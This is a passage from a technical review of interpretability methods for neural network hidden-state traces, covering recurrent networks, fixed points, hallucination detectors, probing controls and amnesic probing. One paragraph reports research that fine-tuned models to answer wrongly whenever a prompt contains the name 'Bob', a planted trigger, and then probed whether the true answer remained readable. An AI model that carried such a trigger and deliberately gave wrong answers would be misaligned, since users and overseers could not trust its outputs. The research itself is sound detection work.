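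StALT also uses raw distances, so doubling the length of every state would double the score. The rise from the base model to the tuned one could partly reflect longer states, and dividing each distance by the length of the state would test this. Furuya and Tanimura tried replacing distance with cosine similarity between successive tokens. Its AUROC was far below chance on the Qwen3 models, for example 0.16 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, and they concluded that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement. But reversing the sign turns 0.16 into 0.84, which is higher than StALT's 0.81, so on that benchmark a bigger change of direction predicts a correct answer about as well as a bigger movement does. On MATH-500, the reversed cosine reaches only 0.64 to 0.67 in the Qwen3 models, so size seems to add something there.

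## What can be measured in a recurrent network's step-by-step trace?

Researchers study the traces of recurrent networks mainly to find out what a network remembers and for how long. The classic results, from 2015 to 2019, come from LSTMs and similar networks that are tiny by today's standards. These results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same methods on newer designs.

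### Single units

The simplest approach is to follow one unit over time. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of Linux. They colored each character according to the value of one memory cell. Some cells were easy to interpret. One tracked line length, starting high and decaying with each character until the next newline. Others turned on inside quotations or comments, or grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened. A quotation cell kept tracking a quotation for about 230 characters, although training had passed gradients back over only 100.

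The colors showed tanh(c), so this analysis needs the cell states as well as the hidden states. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes a trace-browsing tool that accepts hidden states, cell states or gates, and reports that cell states were easier to work with.

Karpathy and colleagues also counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept most of their contents from step to step. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell consistently discarded its previous contents. The researchers could not explain why gates in the first layer rarely came near either extreme.

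A cutoff of 0.9 is too coarse to measure memory because gates of 0.91 and 0.999 both exceed it but keep old values for very different lengths of time. The meaning of GRU gate statistics also depends on which version of the formula is used. In the version that Karpathy and colleagues give, an update gate near 1 replaces the old state, but in PyTorch's version it keeps the old state.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues say that most units have no such clear meaning, and they cite evidence that interpretable units are no more important to a network's performance than the rest. An LSTM applies its gates entry by entry, so its individual coordinates are more likely to be meaningful than those of a transformer's residual stream. But the network can still spread a quantity over several units. For example, if one unit holds a + b and another holds a − b, neither unit's plot shows a, but half their sum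 does.

### The whole state

Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore analyzed all the units together. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative, and their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. They ran 1,000 test reviews through it, pooled the hidden states from every step, and calculated their principal components. The first two or three captured about 90% of the variance. In untrained networks reading the same reviews, the states spread over many more dimensions, so neither the text nor the architecture alone explains the result.

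On a plot of the first two components, the state starts each review near the middle. Words such as "amazing" move it toward one end, words such as "horrible" move it toward the other, and neutral words usually have little effect.

Pooling many sequences matters because one long trace can look low-dimensional by chance. In a single long random walk through a space with many dimensions, the first principal component captures about 61% of the variance even though the walk favors no direction. Principal component analysis also ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on the output, so the remaining 10% may still affect the output.

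### Speed

Speed measures how far the state moves at each step:

```
speed            = ||h(t+1) - h(t)||
normalized speed = ||h(t+1) - h(t)|| / ||h(t)||
```

A peak shows that the state changed a lot at that step. Calculating both speed and normalized speed is best. The scalar network from the first section had states of 0.762, 0.363 and 0.180. Its speed falls from 0.399 to 0.183, but its normalized speed barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.50. The state is settling toward zero, but the normalized speed does not show this because the state shrinks about as fast as its movements do.

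An LSTM also requires measuring how far the cell state moves at each step, because a change in the output gate can move the hidden state a long way while the cell state stays the same.

A log of a network reading text does not show how much of each change in the hidden state comes from the current word and how much would have happened without it. To measure the change without input, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from states it had visited in the test reviews and ran it with no further words. The normalized speed was often small from the start and approached zero within a few steps, so the network was usually close to a state in which it would stay if no more words arrived. This test required new runs in addition to the logged states.

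### Searching for fixed points

To find a fixed point, the researcher adjusts h to minimize the squared distance between h and F(h, 0), the state one step later with zero input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide this distance by the number of units and accept any result below 10⁻⁸. For a one-layer GRU, the search looks like this:

```python
def q(h):
    zero = torch.zeros(1, len(h), gru.input_size)
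    _, new = gru(zero, h[None])              # one step from each state
    return (new[0] - h).pow(2).mean(dim=-1)

h = logged.clone().requires_grad_()          # one row per starting guess
opt = torch.optim.Adam([h], lr=0.001)

for _ in range(10_000):
    opt.zero_grad()
    q(h).sum().backward()
    opt.step()

points = h.detach()[q(h) < 1e-8]
```

The optimizer changes only `h`, not the network's weights. For an LSTM, the search has to adjust the hidden and cell states together.

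Logged states are good starting guesses because they keep the search near the states that the network uses. The search uses nothing else from the log. It also needs the network's weights, and it evaluates F at states that never occurred, which isn't logging, as the first section explained.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the LSTM, these points lay along a curve running from negative to positive in the direction the output layer reads. The hidden state moves along this curve when an informative word arrives and otherwise stays roughly where it is, so its position acts as a running total. Researchers call this arrangement a line attractor.

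These points are only approximately fixed. A q of 10⁻⁸ allows a typical unit to move by 0.0001 per step, which could add up to 0.0175 over the 175 words of an average Yelp review.

### How long the network remembers

Near a fixed point, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) approximates how the update changes small displacements. Each of its eigenvalues, λ, gives the factor by which a displacement in one particular direction grows or shrinks per step. After t steps, the displacement is λᵗ times its original size. Setting this equal to exp(−t/τ) gives the memory time:

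```
τ = 1 / |log|λ||
```

For λ = 0.999, the logarithm is −0.0010005, so τ is 999.5 tokens. By then, 37% of the displacement remains. The results for other values are:

| λ | Memory time in tokens | Share left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |
| 1.001 | 1,000.5 | 119% |

As the last row shows, the formula's outer absolute value gives a growing displacement almost the same memory time as a shrinking one, so the researcher has to check separately whether |λ| is above 1. The formula is also very sensitive when |λ| is near 1. For example, raising |λ| from 0.999 to 0.9995 doubles the memory time.

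In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 tokens and the next two had about 100. The rest decayed faster, so only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite ways along the slowest direction, and neutral words hardly moved it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network mostly counts positive and negative words.

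The accuracy figures support this conclusion but also show that the task is easy. A simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews, the same classifier scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks. The researchers acknowledge that counting doesn't explain how a network might handle "not bad". The result held for nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset, but the plain recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

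The linear approximation had an error of around 10% for a single step, and the errors accumulated over a review, so the linearized network classified reviews much less accurately than the real one. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, add that it can be unclear which fixed point to use for a given state. They train the recurrent network together with a linear approximation and a second network that chooses the point. This reduced the error substantially on a task that required remembering three binary values. But the joint training also affects the recurrent network, so researchers can't use the method to explain the log of an already trained network.

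### More than two classes

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied these methods to networks that classify short requests by what the user wants. They first used SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests covering seven intents, such as playing music or checking the weather.

In networks with 20 hidden units, four dimensions captured 95% of the variance for the GRU and plain network, and five did for the LSTM. Earlier work on text classification had predicted six, one fewer than the number of classes. The hidden state started at zero for each sentence and moved outward, and sentences with the same intent ended close together. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for compact, well-separated clusters, was 0.72 to 0.83 for the final states. The center of each cluster lay in nearly the same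 direction as the output weights for its intent, with average cosines of 0.93 to 0.96. These measurements used only the log and the output weights, without evaluating F at any new state.

The researchers then searched for fixed points, starting from more than 25,000 logged states. They used half the squared distance, whereas the Yelp study divided it by the number of units, so the same threshold of 10⁻⁸ is eight times stricter here for a 16-unit network. They found stable points, which attract nearby states, and saddle points, which attract states from some directions and repel them in others. The four networks they list had only three to five stable points each, so the seven intent clusters can't each surround their own stable point. One possible explanation is that these short sentences end before the state settles.

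Traces can also help explain errors. Nearly 74% of the examples in ATIS, a dataset of flight enquiries, have the same intent. A GRU trained on it was 93.7% accurate overall. Its F1 score was 0.97 for the most common intent but 0 for questions about meals, which had six training examples. In the state space, the common intents formed separate clusters and most rare ones merged into a single dense region. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish this failure from one in which the states are separate but the output weights point in the wrong direction, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not show.

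### Inferring the update from recordings

When the weights are unavailable, as in neuroscience, researchers can try to infer the update from the recorded states. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) train one network to generate the weights of a second, recurrent network. They adjust the generator and a description of each recording until the recurrent network reproduces the recorded activity, then look for fixed points and eigenvalues in the inferred weights.

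The method was tested on artificial networks whose workings were known. In a memory task, it reproduced the activity with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), and the fixed points it inferred closely resembled the real ones. It was then applied to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets.

Many different weight matrices can produce the same recording, so Jamkhandi and colleagues restrict the search to matrices with a simple, low-rank structure. In another test, they drove an artificial network with sine waves of different frequencies. The inferred eigenvalues changed with the frequency, which they count as a success, and the method failed to recover the expected eigenvalues without the low-rank restriction. However, the original network's recurrent weights stayed fixed in this test, and only its input changed. The fitted model has no separate input term, so its recurrent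 weights have to account for the effects of the input too. Its eigenvalues describe the recorded activity well, but they aren't those of the network that produced it. Anyone who logs their own network can avoid this ambiguity by saving the inputs and weights.

### Iterations in depth-recurrent transformers

Depth-recurrent transformers add a different kind of sequence, the iterations at a single token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn and write each iteration as:

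```
s(i) = R( e, s(i-1) )
```

Here R is the core block, e is the output of the opening layers, and s(0) is the random starting state. Including e in every iteration lets the state depend on the text instead of the random start. The scalar network shows how this works if its input is 1 at every step, so that h(t) = tanh(0.5 h(t−1) + 1):

| Iteration | Starting from −1 | Starting from 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
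| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.905 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.896 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.005 |

Geiping and colleagues call this property path independence. A user can check it in Huginn by recording the states for the same prompt under several random seeds and measuring the distances between them at each iteration. If the distances don't fall close to the noise floor, the last state still depends on the seed.

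Not every state settles at a point. Geiping and colleagues report that the behavior depends on the context, and that some states orbit when the prompt requires numerical reasoning. Speed alone can't distinguish an orbit from a steady drift, so the distance from an earlier state is also needed:

| Pattern | Speed | Distance from an earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | falls toward zero | levels off |
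| Orbiting | stays above zero | rises and falls repeatedly |
| Drifting | stays above zero | keeps growing |

For example, a state that cycles through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) always has a speed of 1.41, but returns to its starting point every four iterations.

The first few iterations should be analyzed separately because their states still contain much of the random initial state. As in post-norm models, subtracting each state from the next doesn't give the core block's contribution.

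These patterns matter when choosing the number of iterations. Huginn's accuracy levels off after fewer iterations on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, than on GSM8K, a set of math problems. But extra iterations don't always help. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling of modern looped models as unreliable and argues that understanding their hidden-state dynamics is crucial to fixing it.

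### How abruptly information appears

Rahbar compared Huginn with ordinary transformers and Mamba using the Ignition Index. Rahbar trained a probe at each layer to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy across layers. The index, β, is the steepness of this curve, which rises from 10% to 90% of its height in 4.39/β layers. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available to the whole brain abruptly, although Rahbar stresses that the index doesn't measure consciousness.

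| Model type | Mean β | Without fits at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformers | 130.0 | 77.2 |
| Huginn, by layer | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| Mamba | 68.7 | 36.4 |

Rahbar had predicted that Huginn would score highest. When it didn't, he measured Huginn along its iterations instead and got 234.8. He sees this as support for a refined version of the prediction, but he chose this measurement after seeing the first result. Randomly shuffling the labels lowered the average score across 11 models from 113.1 to 11.8. The shuffled test for Huginn didn't finish in time.

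The β values are hard to interpret. A β of 130 means a rise over 0.034 layers, but a trace has no states between layers. If accuracy jumps between two neighboring layers, a β of 20 fits almost as well as a β of 300. The software capped β at 300, and 23% of the fits reached that limit, mostly when the input was so damaged that the probes performed near chance.

The Mamba average of 68.7 is also puzzling, because the two Mamba models have individual averages of 78.9 and 111.5, and an average over the same fits should lie between those values. Rahbar notes that he calculated the group averages differently, from individual fits, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy. Averaging the published values for each model gives 95 for Mamba and 149 for ordinary transformers. Mamba's average is still lower, but GPT-2 Small and the smallest Pythia model score lower than one of the Mamba models. With only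 two Mamba models, this is weak evidence about recurrent designs in general.

### Lenses and probes on Mamba and RWKV

The logit lens and tuned lens work on some recurrent language models with little change. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested them on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV. In both designs, each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a pre-norm transformer, so the same formulas apply. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

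In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses returned the current input token rather than a prediction of the next one. These Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so a state that has barely changed since the embedding gives a high score to its own token. The lens output is correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as the model's prediction.

Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and a transformer of similar size to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained probes on the layer outputs for easy questions containing "Alice", where the models answered correctly, and tested them on hard questions containing "Bob". With logistic regression, the AUROC for predicting the correct answer was 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer. With a simpler probe based on average differences, it was 0.78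 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer. Information about the correct answer was therefore still readable in both models when their output was wrong.

These lenses and probes read only the layer outputs. Paulo and colleagues changed the recurrent state in a separate steering experiment, which altered the models' behavior, but they left reading predictions or knowledge directly from that state to future work.

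## How does a log serve as a baseline, and what can it not show?

A single trace is hard to interpret. A hidden-state norm of 50 at layer 20 could be normal for the model or ten times too large. A baseline, meaning a reference set of traces recorded under stated conditions, makes it possible to tell which.

### Uses of a baseline

Researchers often use a log to compare versions of a model. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so its coordinates usually still line up with the original's, and a researcher can feed both models the same tokens and subtract their states. Subtraction doesn't work for two models trained separately, so CKA is more suitable for comparing them.

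The versions can also be checkpoints from one training run. *TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) presents a toolkit whose hooks record hidden states at regular intervals during training, and demonstrates it on a two-layer transformer trained on 50,000 artificial sentences. Probes for the main roles in a sentence, such as who acts and what they do, settled early, while probes for locations and destinations kept fluctuating. This order may not generalize, since the demonstration covers only one run. If a probe trained at one checkpoint fails at the next, the information may have moved to a different direction instead of disappearing. Training a new probe at each checkpoint distinguishes these cases.

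A baseline can also show how the model responds to different kinds of input, or which runs are unusual. Finding unusual runs requires knowing how much normal states vary in each direction. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a distance of 5 from the mean is unremarkable in the first but is five standard deviations in the second. The Mahalanobis distance extends this idea to correlated coordinates by using the covariance matrix. At a width of 4,096, estimating that matrix well takes far more than 4,096 independent states, so it is safer to reduce the states to a few dozen principal components first.

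Even a good threshold produces many false alarms when the behavior of interest is rare. If 100 of a million requests show the behavior and 1% of the others exceed the threshold, there will be about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the threshold catches all 100 real cases, they will make up only about 1% of the alarms.

Finally, every intervention needs the unaltered run for comparison, as in the scalar network from the first section.

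### Designing the comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model processes false statements differently from true ones, and finds that the average norm at layer 20 is higher for the false ones. There are many dull explanations. The false statements might be longer, so their last tokens sit at later positions, or they might contain rarer words. Each explanation calls for its own control:

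| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Record the same text twice | numerical noise |
| Match length and token position | effects of position |
| Run an untrained network on the same texts | the words and the architecture, without any learning |
| Shuffle the words in each text | vocabulary, as opposed to word order |
| Shuffle the labels "true" and "false" | an analysis that finds differences in any data |
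| Repeat on new prompts | a pattern specific to the first prompts |

The comparison with an untrained network was decisive in the work of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, because the low-dimensional traces appeared only after training. A difference between recordings has to exceed the noise floor and also be large compared with the variation between prompts.

The researcher should choose the prompts, the layer and the measure before looking at the results. If a model has 37 states per token and the researcher tests each one at a 5% false-positive rate, about two layers will appear significant on average even when there is no real difference. Neighboring layers are so similar that these false positives tend to occur in several adjacent layers at once, which makes them look more convincing. A researcher with no good reason to pick a layer in advance can choose it using half of the prompts and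 test it on the other half.

### Tokens are not independent samples

A log of 200 prompts with 100 tokens each contains 20,000 states per layer, but it doesn't contain 20,000 independent pieces of evidence. Tokens in one prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how similar their values are. For n prompts of m tokens:

```
effective sample = n m / ( 1 + (m - 1) ρ )
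```

With a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the effective sample is about 650, meaning that 650 independent tokens would give an equally precise average. Treating all 20,000 tokens as independent makes the error bars too narrow by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.7.

The formula comes from the variance of a prompt's average. If a single token has variance 1, the average of 100 tokens has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, or 0.3 + 0.007. Adding tokens shrinks only the 0.007. This has a practical consequence for what to log:

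| Prompts | Tokens from each | States per layer | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 651 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 665 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 5,405 |

The last row uses the same storage as the second but gives eight times the effective sample size. This gain applies only to estimating averages, because measuring change over time still requires unbroken stretches of recording.

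The formula assumes that any two tokens in a prompt are equally correlated, which is only roughly true, and ρ differs between layers and measures. A simpler approach is to reduce each prompt to one number and then resample whole prompts. For two models that processed the same prompts, this code gives a 95% interval for the average difference:

```python
import torch

def interval(a, b, n=10_000):        # one value per prompt, in the same order
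    d = (a - b).float()
    i = torch.randint(len(d), (n, len(d)))
    return d[i].mean(dim=1).quantile(torch.tensor([0.025, 0.975]))
```

Subtracting one model's norm from the other's on each prompt makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the norms for three prompts are 40, 60 and 80 in one model and 41, 61 and 81 in the other, they vary a lot across prompts, but the difference between the models is 1 every time.

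The same reasoning applies to testing a probe. If tokens from one prompt are in both the training set and the test set, the probe can score well by using features specific to that prompt. All tokens from a prompt therefore belong on the same side of the split. If 200 prompts come from 10 templates, all prompts from one template also belong on the same side.

### Clusters made of zeros

A forum thread about a small language model shows how easily analysis can create structure. In *Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama*, a developer describes grouping the states of generated tokens into regions by how they move. A commenter tried something similar on 24 generated texts of up to 96 tokens. The commenter's measures included distance from the previous state, which is undefined at the first step, and curvature, which needs two previous states.

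The commenter's first version filled these missing values with zeros. The clustering produced two very clean groups, one containing the first step of every text and the other containing every second step. A clustering program treats zero as an ordinary number, so it found 24 tokens with exactly the same values. Both groups disappeared when the commenter marked the values as missing and left out the first two steps.

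The commenter also fitted the regions on some of the texts, froze them, and applied them to the rest. The new texts fell into the regions about as often as the old ones did, even when they came from unfamiliar kinds of prompt. That suggests the regions were not specific to the texts used to define them, but it doesn't show what they represent. When the commenter repeated the clustering with the hidden vectors alone, the new regions barely matched the originals (an agreement score of about 0.05, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Clustering with only the movement measures and the model's output confidence gave a score of about 0.85, so the "hidden-state regions" mostly reflected movement and confidence.

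Another check was to shuffle the order of the regions within each text. In the training texts, a token stayed in its predecessor's region 26.5% of the time, compared with 24.3% after shuffling. So the order mattered slightly, and the typical stay in a region lasted one token. These are informal results from one small experiment, though the controls would suit a much larger one.

### Detecting hallucinations: the ICR Probe

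Many researchers use traces to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, base their detector on how each layer updates the residual stream. They propose that a hallucination may show a different balance between information attention collects from the context and information the MLP supplies from the model's weights.

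For each token t and layer, they calculate:

```
u(t)   = h(l+1,t) - h(l,t)
p(t,j) = u(t) · h(l+1,j) / ||h(l+1,j)||     for each token j in the context
ICR(t) = JSD( softmax of p(t,j) over j,  attention from t to j )
```

The second line measures how far the update points toward each token's state. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two sets of weights and is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they hardly overlap. Zhang and colleagues average attention over all heads and keep only the tokens that receive the most. They take a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the MLP did.

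That interpretation is open to doubt because attention multiplies a token's state by trained matrices instead of copying it directly. If those matrices turned the state by 90 degrees, the update would have no component along the original state, even though attention had produced the whole update. The score could still be useful for detection even if it doesn't measure what its name, Information Contribution to Residual Stream, suggests.

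The detector averages the scores over tokens to get one number per layer, then feeds these numbers to a small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with four question-answering datasets. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and it beat every competing method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. SAPLMA, a 2023 method that trains a classifier directly on hidden states, did better on TriviaQA with Llama and Qwen.

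Most of the signal came from the hidden states. On Gemma 2, replacing the real attention scores with equal weights lowered AUROC only from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80. The small drop is convenient because fast attention kernels don't store the scores.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another. AUROC stayed at 0.66 or higher, and the average drop was 8.61%, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA. They conclude that layer-by-layer updates depend less on the particular dataset than the states themselves do.

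### Do these detectors survive new data?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors under one set of conditions and got much worse results for the ICR Probe. The table shows average AUROC on question answering, where perplexity is a simple measure of how unlikely the model found its own answer:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
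| ICR Probe | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues trained and tested the detector within each dataset, so its poor performance wasn't a failure to transfer between datasets. Their models, prompts and labels differed from the original study's, and they extracted the features with their own pipeline, so a difference in the code could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, the original figures are weak evidence that tracking updates works better than a plain probe.

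One reason published detector scores can be too high is that the text alone may reveal which answers are hallucinated. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods, though not the ICR Probe. In its version of the HaluEval dataset, the prompt contained both the right answer and the hallucinated one. A control that compared the wording of the two answers, without using hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe, which uses differences between layers, scored 0.96 on this dataset but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

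The other reason is that a dataset may mix tasks with different error rates. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong in task A and 20% in task B, and the tasks are equally common. A detector that recognizes only the task, and labels every answer in task A a hallucination, has an AUROC of 0.80 even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either task.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into text, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarizing. A rule that predicted hallucinations from the task alone scored 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, scored 0.73 overall but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks.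 A simple probe of the hidden states identified the data-to-text task perfectly, so a detector could easily have learned to recognize the task instead of the error.

This problem is more serious in some cases than in others. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.894 for its probe on the pooled RAGTruth data and 0.859 when averaged over tasks.

Changing the dataset often removes most of the signal. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama 2's states for RAGTruth. Its AUROC was 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on HaluBench, a dataset of freely written answers. It scored 0.80 on new examples from HaluBench and 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets. Training on RAGTruth and testing on HaluBench gave 0.31, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, so a pattern that accompanied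 errors in one dataset tended to accompany correct answers in the other.

Probes seem to transfer better when less changes between training and use. *HACK* (2025) reports a loss of less than 5% when probes trained with one style of prompt detect the same kind of hallucination under another. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model's output also work well on text from other models. Both results are consistent with the failures above, because a new prompt style or text from a different model is a smaller change than a new task. A detector intended for real use therefore has to pass a test on the kinds of task it will encounter, including any absent from its training data.

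### Readable is not the same as used

Even a detector that works on every dataset shows only that a state contains information. The model may never use it. Consider a network that classifies film reviews and has two hidden units. The first is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The second is 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. The output score is 1 times the first unit plus 0 times the second:

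| Review | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Score with unit 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, short | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, long | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Negative, short | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe on unit 2 identifies the review's length with 100% accuracy, but deleting the unit doesn't change the network's output. The log can be even more misleading if length and opinion are correlated. If 90% of the long reviews in the sample are positive and 90% of the short ones are negative, unit 2 predicts the output 90% of the time, even though it has no effect on it.

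*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding in a trained transformer with eight layers. The model was taught artificial facts equivalent to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and some combined facts, such as the year Barack's wife was born. It learned its training examples quickly but could answer new combinations only after much longer training, a delay known as grokking. In one setting, it fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations was then at most 9.2% and approached 100% only after roughly 50 times as many steps.

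Throughout this period, the logit lens could read the intermediate answer (Michelle, in this example) from a state at layer 5. To test whether the model used that state, Wang and colleagues replaced it with the state from a run on a slightly different input and counted how often the final prediction changed. The effect was very weak at the start of the period and grew significantly. They infer that the model had first memorized most combined facts without going through the intermediate answer. Someone who logged only that state would have found "Michelle" in both the early and the late model, and could not have told that the early model hardly used it.

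### Control tasks and amnesic probing

A probe's accuracy raises two questions, and researchers developed different tests for them. The first is whether the probe learned the task itself, since a flexible classifier can do that using the hidden state only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies this method to a part-of-speech dataset, explaining that a probe might just memorize that "walk" is usually a verb.

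Because the labels are random, nothing in training would have led the network to encode them, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe's own learning. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one has a selectivity of 5 points. A probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, and its real-task accuracy is better evidence about the network even though it is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that, on part-of-speech labels, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy.

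One weakness of control tasks is that a probe can easily match words to their random labels if the hidden state makes each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that probes with prompts and scored 74.48% on random labels. This made it the least selective method by this measure, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats low selectivity as leaving the source of a probe's success unclear.

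Random labels also have to be assigned in a way that tests for the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct result. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the stricter control, so position alone can't explain their results. The average gain in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

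None of this shows whether the network uses the information. In the film-review example, the probe on unit 2 would pass any control task. Elazar and colleagues addressed this second question in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Their method removes a property from the hidden state and measures how the model's predictions change. It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction that the probe reads, and repeats until no linear probe can find the property. For a direction w of length 1, one deletion is:

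```
h' = h - (w · h) w
```

Removing the direction w = (1, 0) from the state h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's states and found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property to predict words. Researchers need to compare the effect of a removal with that of deleting the same number of random directions, because any large deletion may damage the predictions.

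Deletion can also miss information that the model does use. Suppose both units in the film-review network contained the opinion and the output score were their sum. Deleting either unit would change the score from 2 to 1 but not the classification, because the other unit would be enough. Such duplication seems to be common in large models. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucinations in medical language models, reports that random sets of a few hundred neurons detected hallucinations almost as well as the best selection. In the BioMistral model, 500 random neurons did better than the full layer, with an AUROC of 0.807 against 0.769. When information is that widespread, finding it in a neuron reveals very little about that neuron's role.

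### What logs can do that interventions cannot

Logs also count as evidence, and interventions can mislead by putting the network into a state that never occurs naturally, where its behavior may be irrelevant. Suppose the film-review network's output were unit 1 multiplied by the square of unit 2. Unit 2 is always 1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and the review's length never affects the output. But setting unit 2 to 0 makes every score 0, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network relies on length.

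Swapping in a value from another logged run would have avoided the mistake, because changing unit 2 from 1 to −1 leaves the score the same. Logs therefore help in choosing interventions by showing which values each unit naturally takes. The problem can still arise, because two units can each have a natural value and still form a combination that never occurs.

Logs also cover far more inputs than patching does. Because patching takes so many passes, researchers often use it on a small set of constructed prompts, and a mechanism they find there may be rare in ordinary text.

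A log can also refute the claim that a component always does something, which is easier than proving it because a single counterexample from natural text is enough. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labeled a "previous-token head". In 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text, the previous token received the head's highest attention score in only 42% of cases. The head may still have that role in the task where researchers first studied it, but the label is too general.

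### From observation to test: attention sinks

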